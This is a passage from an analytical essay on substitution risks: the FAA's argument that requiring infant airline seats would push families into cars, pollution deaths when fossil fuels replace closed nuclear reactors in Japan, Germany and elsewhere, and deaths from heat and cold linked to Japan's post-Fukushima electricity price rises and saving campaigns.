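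The screening study is more useful, though it covers all travellers and concerns extra time rather than extra expense. Families with babies could respond more strongly, because they usually pay their own fares and one car carries everybody for the same petrol. But they could also respond less, because two days on the road with a baby would be miserable. David Tourtellotte, who had paid $200 for his daughter's seat on a trip from Washington to Florida, told the 1996 hearing that driving would have taken at least two days each way.

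The flight attendants' union raised a more technical objection at that hearing. The FAA had relied on research into how many people stop flying when fares rise. That research doesn't measure how many of them drive instead, which economists call the cross-elasticity. The union was right, and this is the weakest point in the FAA's case. But the FAA's argument requires only a few travellers to switch to driving. The agency's 2011 figures put the break-even diversion at 0.2%, and the corrections described earlier raise it to just under 0.4%.

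Suppose a fare rise of 23% to 45% made only about 6% of parents give up flying, the same share as among average passengers facing a longer wait for baggage screening. The rule would then break even if one in 30 of those parents drove instead, or one in 18 with the corrected numbers. If only 1.4% stopped flying, the bottom of the study's range, the break-even share would be about one in 7, or one in 4 with the corrected numbers. It is hard to believe that so few would drive, especially on short trips. The exception is the case the NTSB had in mind, in which airlines charge little or nothing for the baby's seat and hardly anybody is priced out.

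Direct evidence on these families is scarce. At an NTSB forum in December 2010, the FAA said it had no data on how many of the 6.3 million under-twos who flew in 2009 had used a restraint, and the paediatrician Dennis Durbin complained of a notable lack of good data on children's safety in airliners. The airlines' representative believed the "vast majority" of parents brought a restraint but knew of no figures (Rosenkrans 2011, *Collective Wisdom*). If he was right, most families already pay for a seat or find an empty one, and a rule would divert fewer people to cars and save fewer babies than the FAA calculated.

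Children's second birthdays may offer a better test, because every family that flies with a lap baby faces the fare rise then. Jim Lightfoot, the congressman behind the 1996 bill, asked how many families stop flying when a child turns two, and guessed that none did. Researchers could count passengers by age in months and see whether the numbers drop after 24 months. They would need to allow for parents who hurry to fit in a free trip before the birthday, and for those who lie about the child's age. One flight attendant told the committee about a "lap child" who was almost four. At the 2010 forum, the airlines' representative said that carriers did not keep passenger lists for long, but that the TSA had recently begun collecting names and birth dates, which might help child safety specialists. No such count seems to have been published, and it would measure how families respond to the fare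 but not how many drive instead.

### The 2024 door-plug accident

In 2006 the NTSB closed its 1995 recommendation for compulsory child restraints and marked the FAA's action unacceptable. It made the recommendation again in 2010 and closed it in 2013 with the same verdict. In 2021 it instead asked the FAA to study why parents do or don't use child restraints and to use the findings to increase voluntary use.

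*Where is the FAA's "Diversion" Theory*, which John Goglia wrote for AIN during the pandemic, calls the diversion argument a pretext for avoiding a rule that the airlines did not want. Goglia, who sat on the Board from 1995 to 2004, noted that health officials were telling Americans that driving was safer than flying because of the virus, and that the FAA had said nothing about the danger of the roads. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the FAA's calculations are right.

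On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. Air rushing out through the hole at row 26 tore clothing and belongings from passengers nearby. One mother told a flight attendant she thought her son had gone out through the hole, according to interviews quoted by CNN, but he had not. Three children on board were riding on adults' laps. All three were at least five rows from the hole, and none was hurt.

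The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), warned that an adult near the hole might have been unable to hold on to a child, particularly at a higher altitude. The Board criticised the FAA for promoting voluntary use "rather than mandating their use as we have long recommended". It repeated its three recommendations from 2021 but did not make a new request for a rule, although some coverage, including CNN's, took the criticism as one. Two of the recommendations ask the FAA to carry out the study of parents' decisions and act on it. The third asks three airline associations to run programmes to increase the use of restraints and collect data on the results. By June 2025 the FAA and the associations had started this work but not finished it.

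The FAA replied that it took the recommendations seriously and that an approved restraint is the safest place for a child under two. A spokesperson told CNN that the agency still feared the need for an extra ticket would lead more families to drive. The airlines' trade association did not say whether it wanted a rule.

The accident does little to change the FAA's calculation. Even if one of the three children had died, there would have been four preventable deaths in about 44 years, still roughly one a decade, assuming no others since the FAA's 2011 review. The study of parents' decisions could matter more if it asks them what they would do if they had to pay for the seat.

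## Air-pollution deaths when fossil fuels replace nuclear power

Substitution is easier to establish for electricity than for infant airline seats, where the FAA never found out how many families would drive if a baby needed a ticket. A grid must match supply to demand second by second, so when a reactor stops, either other power stations produce more or customers use less. If those stations burn coal, oil or gas, the extra air pollution causes some people downwind to die earlier.

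Most of the harm comes from fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and reach deep into the lungs. Some leave the chimney as soot and ash, and others form when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the air, often far from the plant. People who breathe more of these particles for years die earlier on average, mainly from heart and lung disease.

As with the extra road deaths, researchers can only calculate the deaths from added air pollution, because nobody can name the victims or pick them out of annual totals. *Burden of disease in Germany attributed to ambient particulate matter pollution* attributes 27,040 deaths in 2019 to fine particles, or 2.82% of all deaths, which implies that about 959,000 people died in Germany that year. If closing some reactors added 0.1 micrograms of particles to each cubic metre of air that Germans breathe, and each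 extra microgram raised death rates by 0.6% (both invented numbers), about 575 more people would die each year.

Closing a reactor removes the first term of the formula for total risk, because the regulated activity stops. The substitute's danger remains, as does the harm to people who do without the power, some of whom suffer from cold or heat. The harm from lacking that power needs to be counted separately.

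### What ran instead of the reactors

Reactors produced a quarter of Japan's electricity in 2010 and none in 2014. A major reason was that the government required them to meet stricter safety standards after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Kharecha and Sato (2019) report in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* that fossil fuels supplied 64% of Japan's electricity in 2010 and 78% in 2017. Renewables grew from 11% to 19% over the same period, so with no nuclear power in 2014, fossil fuels probably supplied between 81% and 89% that year.

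Japan neither imports nor exports electricity, so all the replacement power came from domestic plants. Between 2011 and 2017, gas plants produced 633 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) more than they would have at their 2010 level, and coal plants produced 155 TWh more. Oil plants also produced more for the first two years.

Germany chose to close its reactors. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of all 17, but days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 it ordered eight to stop, and that August it made those closures permanent. Two of the eight were already idle, Brunsbüttel since 2007 and Krümmel since 2009. The other nine closed between 2015 and April 15, 2023. These dates come from *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute.

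German fossil-fuel use did not rise as Japan's did. Coal burning increased in 2012 and 2013, but coal's share of electricity fell from 44% in 2010 to 37% in 2017, and the total fossil share fell from 57% to 51%. Renewables grew to a third of electricity. The claim that the closures killed people in Germany therefore implies that pollution would have fallen faster without them. That can be true, but checking it requires an estimate of what Germany would have done with its reactors still running.

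### Deaths per terawatt-hour

The simplest way to estimate the deaths is to multiply the lost nuclear output by the estimated number of deaths per TWh from the fuel that replaced it. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson published the best-known estimates of deaths per TWh in *The Lancet* in 2007, including 24.5 for European coal.

Kharecha and Sato, climate scientists at Columbia University, calculated their own figures for deaths per TWh of electricity in Japan and Germany. They started from a 2015 estimate of how many people outdoor air pollution killed in each country in 2010, and took the part due to power stations, about 4,250 deaths in Japan and 4,420 in Germany. They attributed 86.2% of these deaths to coal in both countries, because coal plants released that share of the sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from US power generation. They then divided by the electricity that coal produced.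 For Germany, 4,420 × 86.2% is about 3,800 deaths, and dividing by roughly 270 TWh gives 14 per TWh. For Japan the result is 12. A similar method gives 0.77 for Japanese gas.

The weak step is assuming that coal caused 86.2% of power-station pollution in Japan, as it did in the United States. Japan burned much more gas and oil for each unit of coal, so coal's share was probably lower there. If so, the factor of 12 is too high and the factor for gas is too low.

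A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 TWh a year. The table shows how many people would die each year if a single fuel replaced all of that electricity.

| What replaces the reactor | Deaths per TWh | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, Japan | 0.77 | 6 |
| Coal, Japan | 12 | 95 |
| Coal, Germany | 14 | 110 |
| Coal, Europe (2007 factor) | 24.5 | 190 |
| Coal, world average (2013 factor) | 29 | 230 |

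Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen had used the last factor in 2013. Strictly, the deaths the reactor would have caused should be subtracted from each figure, but they are so few, even including accidents, that the results barely change.

Estimated deaths depend much more on which fuel replaces nuclear power than on which study's death rates are used. Published death rates for coal differ by a factor of a little over two, while coal is about 16 times as deadly as gas in the Japanese figures. An estimate based on the wrong replacement fuel can therefore be off by a factor of ten or more.

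### What the figure of 28,000 compares

Kharecha and Sato report that Japan and Germany could have prevented 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017. This figure is the sum of three numbers, and only one of them is the number of deaths caused by switching from nuclear to fossil fuels, though people often repeat the total as if it were that number.

The largest estimate is 21,000 deaths in Japan. Kharecha and Sato supposed that Japan had kept nuclear output at its 2010 level and cut coal by the amount it actually cut nuclear. At 12 deaths per TWh, 21,000 deaths correspond to about 1,750 TWh over seven years, or 250 TWh a year. By the same arithmetic, Japan's coal plants produced about 305 TWh in 2010, so in this scenario Japan gives up about four-fifths of its coal power within a few years. The estimate of 4,600 deaths in Germany comes from the same kind of scenario.

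Only the remaining 2,300 deaths are an estimate of what happened. The estimate comes from multiplying Japan's extra 155 TWh of coal by 12 deaths per TWh and its extra 633 TWh of gas by 0.77. It leaves out the extra oil, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

Adding the 2,300 deaths to the 21,000 also seems to count some electricity twice. If the reactors had produced the missing 1,750 TWh, Japan could have cut fossil generation by 1,750 TWh and kept the same supply. The combined total is only possible if Japan cut that much coal and another 789 TWh of coal and gas, with nothing to replace the extra 789 TWh. With supply unchanged, Japan could have prevented at most 21,000 deaths, and the total for both countries is about 25,600.

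In a middle case, which Kharecha and Sato did not calculate, Japan would have kept its reactors running and used them to cut coal and gas in the proportions in which those two fuels grew. That mix, about 20% coal and 80% gas, causes about 3 deaths per TWh.

| Comparison for Japan, 2011–2017 | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|
| Coal and gas output stays at its 2010 level | 2,300 |
| Reactors run, and displace gas and coal in a 4:1 ratio | about 5,200 |
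| Reactors run, and Japan cuts only coal | 21,000 |

The middle row is probably the closest to what Japan would have done with its reactors running. Imported gas was expensive, so utilities with working reactors would presumably have cut gas and oil before coal. The 21,000 figure shows what Japan could have achieved by cutting coal instead of nuclear power (Kharecha and Sato, 2019, *How Energy Choices After Fukushima Impacted Human Health and the Environment*). All three rows also use 2010 as the baseline, which includes output from Fukushima Daiichi, whose wrecked reactors could not have kept running under any rules.

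### Following the pollution from each plant

In the second method, researchers estimate which power stations replaced the nuclear output, how much more each one emitted and who breathed the pollution, instead of using a national factor. This takes far more data, but the fuel mix is based on evidence, and pollution from a plant upwind of a city counts for more than the same amount from a plant on a windy coast.

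In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used machine learning and hourly output records from each power plant to estimate how the closures after Fukushima affected the rest of the power system. They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost power. They put the total cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths due to local air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident for the closures to look worthwhile.

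A higher estimate from their earlier working paper still circulates. It was $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion came from a rise of around 12% in local air pollution and the resulting 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. That is about $7.9 million per death. The published range is clearly lower, since $12.2 billion was worth about €11 billion at the time. The lower cost could reflect fewer deaths, a lower value for each death, or both, so the 1,100 deaths can't be assumed to apply to the published range.

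The estimate of 1,100 deaths a year still looks plausible as an order of magnitude. Kharecha and Sato's estimate of 4,600 deaths in Germany over seven years comes to about 660 a year, and 1,100 would be 4% of all the deaths that fine particles caused in Germany in 2019.

### Smaller babies in the Tennessee Valley

All the death counts given so far are calculated. Edson Severnini, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, searched health records for signs of harm after an earlier set of shutdowns.

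After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators inspected nuclear plants much more strictly. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, stopped all three reactors at Browns Ferry in March 1985 and both at Sequoyah in August. The safety problems were serious. Inspectors had found 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years, and a contractor reported that Sequoyah's reactors could not be shut down safely in an accident. The Browns Ferry outage lasted about five years and the Sequoyah outage about three.

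Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, chose to study the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) because it produced all its own power, so its other plants had to make up for the nuclear shutdown. Coal replaced the lost nuclear output about one for one. Because some of the TVA's 11 large coal plants increased their output a lot and others hardly at all, he sorted the counties around them into four groups by the size of the increase. He then compared births in the 18 months before the shutdown with those in the 18 months after it.

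Total suspended particles, an older measure that includes coarse dust, rose from 40–50 to 50–60 micrograms per cubic metre in the counties with the largest increase, still below the legal limit of 75. Babies there weighed about 134 grams less than expected from the trend in unaffected counties. In the published version of the study, birth weight fell by about 5% near the Paradise plant in Kentucky, which increased its output most. Severnini called this "really, really surprising" in Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*.

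This surprising result calls for some caution because it depends on births around a handful of coal plants, where a local change unrelated to power could have affected birth weights. A drought was also cutting the TVA's hydroelectric output, so the reactor shutdown was not the only reason coal plants ran harder. That affects how much blame belongs to the shutdown, but not whether the extra smoke harmed the babies. The result also concerns birth weight rather than deaths, although Science News notes that low birth weight is associated with poorer health and lower earnings later in life.

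### A whole country without reactors

The best evidence on the effects of an American nuclear phaseout today comes from a model. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Davis, simulated the grid with every nuclear plant shut down to estimate which coal, gas and oil plants would run more. They then modeled how each plant's emissions would move and react in the atmosphere, and estimated that the pollution would cause 5,200 additional deaths a year, according to S&P Global's *Total US nuclear shutdown would increase air pollution mortality* (2023).

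American reactors produce roughly 800 TWh a year, so 5,200 deaths come to about 6.5 per TWh, about half the 14 that Kharecha and Sato use for American coal. They estimated that a gradual American phaseout between 2018 and 2035 would cause over 100,000 deaths if the reactors could have replaced coal instead. At 6.5 deaths per TWh, the total would be a little under 50,000. Most of the difference is probably due to gas, which replaces some of the nuclear output in the simulation.

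In the same simulation, fewer people die if the country adds more renewables. If coal plants close along with the reactors, the harm moves to different places.

The team also estimated that the additional carbon dioxide from one year without reactors would cause another 80,000 to 100,000 deaths from climate change over the rest of the century, far more than the particles would. This estimate is much less certain, because it depends on how people adapt to heat over many decades, but it weakens the case for gas as a harmless substitute. Gas kills about a sixteenth as many people as coal through particles, but it emits more than half as much carbon dioxide per TWh.

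### Why recent German estimates differ fourfold

Two estimates of the deaths from Germany's nuclear phase-out have appeared since 2025, and two people worked on both. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) uses hourly data on power generation to estimate that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The WePlanet report estimates about 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes up to March 2026. An earlier edition's figure of 19,200 deaths still appears in the press, for example in Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026).

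Both estimates come to about 25 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the gap between them seems to come from how much replacement fuel the closures required rather than how deadly that fuel was. The WePlanet report counts the full shortfall in nuclear output from its 2010 level of 132.9 TWh a year, about 1,090 TWh in all. The other estimate's hourly grid data begin only in 2015, which probably explains much of why its total is smaller.

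The assumed number of deaths per TWh matters almost as much. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues used health indicators from *The Lancet* and assumed that coal replaced 98% of the lost output until 2023. Kharecha and Sato's figure for Germany, 14 deaths per TWh, would give about 15,000 deaths for the same 1,090 TWh instead of 24,000.

A fixed factor also does not account for changes in the plants. *Health Impacts of Germany's Proposed Coal Power Plant Emissions Limits*, from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, projects 26,000 deaths from German coal plants between 2022 and 2038. Fitting the best pollution controls to the plants that run beyond 2030 would cut that to 9,200. If plants have become cleaner since 2007, a factor from that year overstates the deaths.

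The relationship between exposure and death is uncertain too. Kharecha and Sato allowed for a death toll 50% lower or 30% higher than their central figures, and they noted newer research suggesting that fine particles kill substantially more people than their sources assumed. The hardest question is how harmful low concentrations are, because most people downwind of a modern plant breathe only slightly more pollution. Severnini found no statistically significant effect on birth weight below 50 micrograms of total particles and suggested that this might be a safe level. But *Environmental Burden of Disease due to Emissions*, a study of German coal plants, reports that the World Health Organization recognised harm down to very low concentrations in its 2021 guidelines. If there were a safe level and most Germans lived below it, the estimates for Germany would be much too high.

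Electricity trade further complicates the German case. Germany exported more electricity than it imported in every year from 2003 to 2017, so the rise in "net imports" that Jarvis and colleagues found means that Germany exported less than it would have without the shutdowns. Plants in neighbouring countries therefore produced more. If these were French reactors or Alpine dams, the extra output caused hardly any deaths, but if they were Polish coal plants, the deaths happened in Poland instead. Multiplying all the lost nuclear output by the death rate for German coal power does not account for this.

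### Did the closures speed up wind and solar power?

Defenders of the phaseout argue that critics compare it with the wrong alternative. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that closing reactors substantially accelerated investment in renewables after 2011, which lowered their cost and helped them spread around the world. It concludes that, once these effects are included, the claim that the phaseout raised carbon emissions "does not seem valid". The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power* (2026) makes a similar case. The foundation is close to the German Greens, who campaigned for the closures.

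If that is right, the phaseout also made solar panels cheaper in other countries, which could have saved many lives. But this depends on the closures having caused the extra wind and solar farms. German subsidies for both began years before Fukushima, and renewable output was already growing in 2011, too early for many new projects to be a response to the accident. The closures may have led to some extra renewable power, but to cancel the loss at home they would have had to add 133 TWh a year that Germany would not otherwise have generated, which is hard to believe.

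The growth of renewables also weakens the critics' case by changing what a reactor would displace. *Assessing the decarbonization of electricity generation in major emitting countries* reports that German coal output fell by 138 TWh, or 51%, between 2015 and 2020, leaving about 133 TWh, the same as nuclear output in 2010. Coal has declined further since then, so if all 17 reactors were running today, they could displace every remaining coal plant and still have power left over. The surplus would be exported or replace gas, which causes less than one death per TWh. Each additional year without reactors therefore causes fewer deaths than the year before, and an estimate that assumes coal replaces all the lost nuclear power will overstate the deaths by a growing margin.

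The phaseout looks bad for health even on the low estimates, because it was never expected to prevent many deaths in an ordinary year. The German evidence suggests that the closures caused between a few hundred and a little over a thousand deaths a year in the 2010s, and probably fewer now.

### Where restarts and closures stand in late 2026

Japan has restarted 15 reactors since 2011, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). The fifteenth is Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, also ran Fukushima Daiichi and had produced no nuclear power for nearly 15 years before that restart. In November 2026 the company postponed restarting a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays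 Reactor Restart*, 2026).

Japanese reactors produced 101 TWh in 2025, about a third of their 2010 output. By Kharecha and Sato's factors, that output prevents about 80 deaths a year if it displaces gas and about 1,200 if it displaces coal. Power Technology's *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026) forecasts only 123 TWh by 2035. A draft government target from June would have new reactors replace up to five old ones by the 2040s and 11 to 14 by the 2050s, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors* (2026).

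Taiwan finished its nuclear phaseout last year and is already trying to reverse it. The last two of its six reactors, both at Maanshan, stopped in July 2024 and May 2025 when their 40-year licences ran out. The Anthropocene Institute's *Save Maanshan* (2026) estimates that the closure has removed 30 TWh of generation and caused 742 deaths. It uses the 2007 factor of 24.5 deaths per TWh and assumes that coal replaced all the lost power. If gas had replaced all of it, the estimate would be 23 deaths, using the Japanese gas factor.

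Taiwan's parliament amended the law on reactors the month the last one stopped, and the regulator has since completed its review of the restart plan (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan*, 2026). The government plans to restart Maanshan in 2028 (Do, Herald Economy, 2026). On November 28, 2026, about 62% of voters backed a referendum to use nuclear power and abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, according to preliminary results (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026).

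Germany no longer has any operating nuclear reactors. The head of the International Energy Agency has called the phaseout a "historic mistake", and debate over it intensified again in spring 2026. Demolition has continued at the closed plants, and even the WePlanet campaigners concede that each year of demolition makes a restart less likely.

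## Deaths from dearer and scarcer electricity after Fukushima

Fossil fuels replaced only part of the electricity that Japan's reactors had produced. According to the figures behind Kharecha and Sato's estimate, the country lost about 250 TWh of nuclear output a year, while its coal and gas plants added about 113 TWh. Oil and renewables covered part of the gap. People and businesses closed the rest by using less, partly because electricity cost more and partly because the government asked them to.

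In the formula for total risk, c is the share of people who cut back on electricity. Old people can die in bedrooms that are too cold in winter or too hot in summer, usually from heart or lung disease.

### Colder homes

Until 2016, households in each of Japan's ten electricity regions could buy from only one company, which needed the industry ministry's permission to raise its prices. When the reactors stopped, the companies restarted old coal, gas and oil plants and applied to raise prices. The ministry approved the increases at different times, so prices jumped in different months in different regions.

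| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai (Osaka) | 44% | 29% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

How much prices rose depended on the replacement fuel as well as the nuclear share. Shikoku had got 43% of its power from reactors, but its prices rose little because it switched mostly to cheap coal.

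Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used these differences to estimate how many people died because electricity became more expensive. They had data on monthly deaths, electricity prices and hourly temperatures from 2007 to 2014 for 21 large cities, home to 28% of Japan's population. A simple comparison of deaths before and after 2011 would also pick up the effects of flu, recessions and an ageing population. But the price rises depended on which power stations the companies owned, not on their customers' health, so they tested whether a freezing hour killed more people in a city where electricity had recently become more expensive. They compared each city with itself in the same month of other years, and controlled for anything that affected every city in a given month or one city throughout a year.

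In the study, a 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3% roughly two months later, after people had seen their bills. The response was clear in winter but too uncertain in summer to distinguish from zero. Each hour below 0°C raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028%, compared with an hour at 15–19°C. A 10% price rise increased this effect of cold by about a third, or 0.01 percentage points.

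About 25,800 people a month died in the 21 cities, which had an average of 237 freezing hours a year. Multiplying 25,800 by 237 and by 0.028% gives about 1,700 cold-related deaths a year. Neidell and colleagues calculated each age group separately and got 1,683, of which they attributed 320 to an average price rise of 5.8% a year. That makes **1,280 deaths in the 21 cities** over 2011–2014. Dividing by 28% gives over 4,500 for the whole country, if the rest of Japan resembles its large cities in climate and response to prices.

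Oddly, higher prices did not make hours between 0°C and 4°C any deadlier, even though these hours were about as deadly as freezing ones and five times as common. If people were dying because they heated their homes less, higher prices should have caused some deaths at these temperatures too.

The total also depends heavily on Sapporo, the only city in the sample from the northern island of Hokkaido. It had about 2,000 freezing hours a year, compared with 43 in the Tokyo region, so by a rough calculation it accounts for about 60% of the freezing hours that people in the sample lived through. Yet electricity prices should matter less there, because many homes in the north burn kerosene or gas instead of heating with air conditioners, as most Japanese homes do. *Sociogeographic Variation in the Effects of Heat and Cold on Daily Mortality* reports that only 16% of homes in Sapporo had an air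 conditioner, compared with 94% in Tokyo.

When Neidell and colleagues left out Hokkaido, the estimated effect of prices per freezing hour became larger but less precise. The finding therefore does not depend on Sapporo, but the estimated number of deaths does. If higher electricity prices caused no deaths there, the total would be roughly 500 to 700, all in the other 20 cities, instead of 1,280.

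The electricity-saving campaigns could also have distorted the estimate, because the government pushed them hardest in the regions that had lost the most nuclear power, where prices also tended to rise most. Neidell and colleagues controlled for each city's average difference from year to year, but not for a campaign's effect on cold nights in particular. Some of the deaths they attribute to prices may have been caused by the campaigns.

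### Hotter homes

From 2011 to 2015 the government set regional targets for cutting summer electricity use below its 2010 level. Only three regions had targets in 2011, including 15% for Tokyo, but almost all had them in 2012. The targets averaged 8.2%. Okinawa, which had no reactors, never had a target. The targets were voluntary for households, but in 2011 large users around Tokyo and in the north-east had to cut their peak demand by 15%, according to *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*.

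Air conditioning used nearly half of household electricity in summer, so the government asked people to set it no lower than 28°C and to use a fan instead if they could. He and Tanaka's *Online Appendix for Energy Saving May Kill* includes a translation of an official 2015 poster that lists a 50% saving for switching to a fan, along with a warning to the elderly to be careful.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) tested whether hot days killed more people where the energy-saving target was higher. It used monthly deaths from 2008 to 2015 in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures, leaving out the three that the tsunami had hit hardest. One extra day with an average temperature above 30°C added 0.093 deaths per 100,000 people with no target, and 0.245 at the average target. For a day between 25°C and 30°C, the increase was 0.038 with no target and 0.102 at the average target. The extra deaths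 were among people over 65. Younger adults also got heatstroke more often, but they mostly recovered.

He and Tanaka estimate that the campaigns caused about **7,710 early deaths a year**, or 0.7% of all deaths in Japan, around 60% of them in summer. They stress the danger of extremely hot days, but their figures imply that most of the summer deaths came on less extreme days. Japan has about three days a year averaging above 30°C and about 55 averaging between 25°C and 30°C. Applying their estimates to roughly 32 million people over 65 gives about 500 deaths on the hottest days and 4,400 on the others. Most of the deaths outside summer came in cold weather.

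Several checks support the result. Before 2011, hot days were no deadlier in regions that later had high targets than in other regions. When He and Tanaka randomly shuffled the targets 1,000 times, only about 1% of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the real one. They also found a similar pattern when they replaced the targets with the share of each region's power lost to idle reactors.

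They calculate that higher prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in summer electricity use, and that appeals, publicity and fear of blackouts explain most of the rest. That could be why Neidell and colleagues, who looked only at prices, found no extra deaths from heat.

### Did heat deaths rise at all?

In *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (2017), Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues found fewer heat deaths, though they had expected more. They used daily deaths from May to September in 2008–2012 and split the prefectures into 15 where electricity use had fallen by more than 10% in the summer of 2011 and 32 where it had fallen less. In each prefecture they compared deaths after a very hot day with deaths after a day of median temperature, both before and after the earthquake.

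| Extra deaths over ten days after a very hot day | 2008–2010 | 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 prefectures with the largest cuts, hottest 5% of days | 8% | 2% |
| 15 prefectures with the largest cuts, hottest 1% of days | 17% | 6% |
| Other 32 prefectures, hottest 5% of days | 2% | 4% |
| Other 32 prefectures, hottest 1% of days | 5% | 7% |

The drop in the 15 prefectures is statistically clear, and it didn't happen because people ignored the campaign. Surveys that Kim and colleagues cite show that households around Tokyo ran their air conditioners for 25% fewer hours in 2011 and set them more than a degree warmer.

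The two results differ more than they appear to. He and Tanaka's estimate means that, at an average target, one very hot day adds an extra 0.19% to a month's deaths, or about 6% of a single day's deaths. At a 15% target it would be about 10%. Kim and colleagues should therefore have found that heat became noticeably deadlier around Tokyo, but their estimate for the 15 prefectures fell by 5% to 9%.

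Differences in design explain part of the gap between the two studies' results. Kim and colleagues' data stop in 2012, and He and Tanaka found their largest effects in 2013–2015. Kim and colleagues also grouped prefectures by what happened in 2011. By 2012 nearly every region had an electricity-saving target, so their comparison group was saving electricity too. These differences would hide a rise in heat deaths but would not make it look like a fall.

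Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatstroke advice issued with the electricity-saving campaign more than made up for the lost cooling. People learned to drink more water, shade their windows and gather in cool places. This is plausible for 2011, when publicity was intense. If the advice faded but people kept saving electricity, heat deaths could have fallen at first and risen later, but nobody seems to have tested this.

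He and Tanaka's main calculation assumes that the danger of a hot day changed over time only with the electricity-saving target, which was zero everywhere before 2011. If hot days became deadlier after 2011 for another reason, such as the over-65s themselves getting older, the calculation would wrongly count part of that increase as an effect of the campaign.

Kim and colleagues also found that heat was no deadlier in Tokyo on days when electricity use was furthest below normal. But their electricity data covered factories and offices as well as homes, so low use did not always mean that old people had turned off their air conditioners.

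A later power cut is a cleaner test of what happens without cooling. After a typhoon hit the Tokyo area in 2019, a 20% loss of electricity more than doubled the effect of heat on ambulance calls for heat illness, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*. The estimated effect on heat deaths was a 5% fall, but the margin of error runs from a 25% fall to a 22% rise, so the outage may have either raised or lowered them.

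Household solar panels provide some indirect evidence, because a family with its own panels can run an air conditioner without paying the higher price. Ko (2026), in *Extreme Temperatures and Health Impacts*, found that very hot days killed fewer people over 65 in prefectures with more panels, but the result only just passes a loose statistical test. The estimated effect is the same size in prefectures where prices had risen most as in the others, and differs only in precision, although Ko reports that the panels helped more where prices had risen most. Ko found no benefit in cold weather, when panels produce less.

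The campaign to save electricity very probably made more old people ill from heat. Its summer death toll is still uncertain and could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 5,000 a year.

### Which policy caused the deaths

If the reactors had kept running, Japan would have had little need for the price rises or the saving campaigns. In that sense the shutdown caused these deaths, with some exceptions. The earthquake and tsunami had also knocked out thermal power stations and the Fukushima Daiichi plant itself, so Tokyo would have been short of power in summer 2011 even if regulators had let every undamaged reactor run.

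The shutdown did not cause all of the price rise either. He and Tanaka attribute 45% of it to the new tariffs that the ministry approved, 35% to the cost of imported fuel and 20% to a surcharge for renewable energy. They think the last two had almost nothing to do with the accident. Counting only the tariff share would cut the 1,280 deaths to under 600. That probably understates the shutdown's effect, because expensive fuel costs a company more when it has to burn more of it.

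However, Neidell and colleagues compared each year's price with the previous year's, not with the price before the accident. If prices rose by 5.8% a year, people in 2014 were paying more than 23% above the 2010 price. Using 2010 prices as the baseline would make the four-year death toll in the 21 cities about 2.5 times as high, or 3,200. Applying both corrections gives roughly 1,400 deaths, close to the published number.

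The saving campaign is harder to separate from the shutdown. He and Tanaka compare Japan with a country that had neither saving targets nor a shortage. Dropping the campaign while the reactors stayed off might have caused blackouts, which are also dangerous, so 7,710 is not the number of lives that cancelling it would have saved.

The government could still have chosen who had to save electricity. Guojun He told the news site Context that when drought leaves China short of hydropower, the country restricts factories rather than households, which hurts companies but protects people. Japan could have asked industry to save more and told pensioners plainly to keep their air conditioners on. Officials who expect to handle a shortage that way can reasonably count fewer deaths against a reactor closure. Otherwise they should count all the deaths, because people will die whether the cause is the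 closure itself or a predictable response to it.

### Adding these deaths to the pollution deaths

Kharecha and Sato attribute 2,300 pollution deaths to the extra coal and gas Japan burned in 2011–2017. These can be added to the deaths from heat and cold without double counting, because the electricity people went without caused no pollution.

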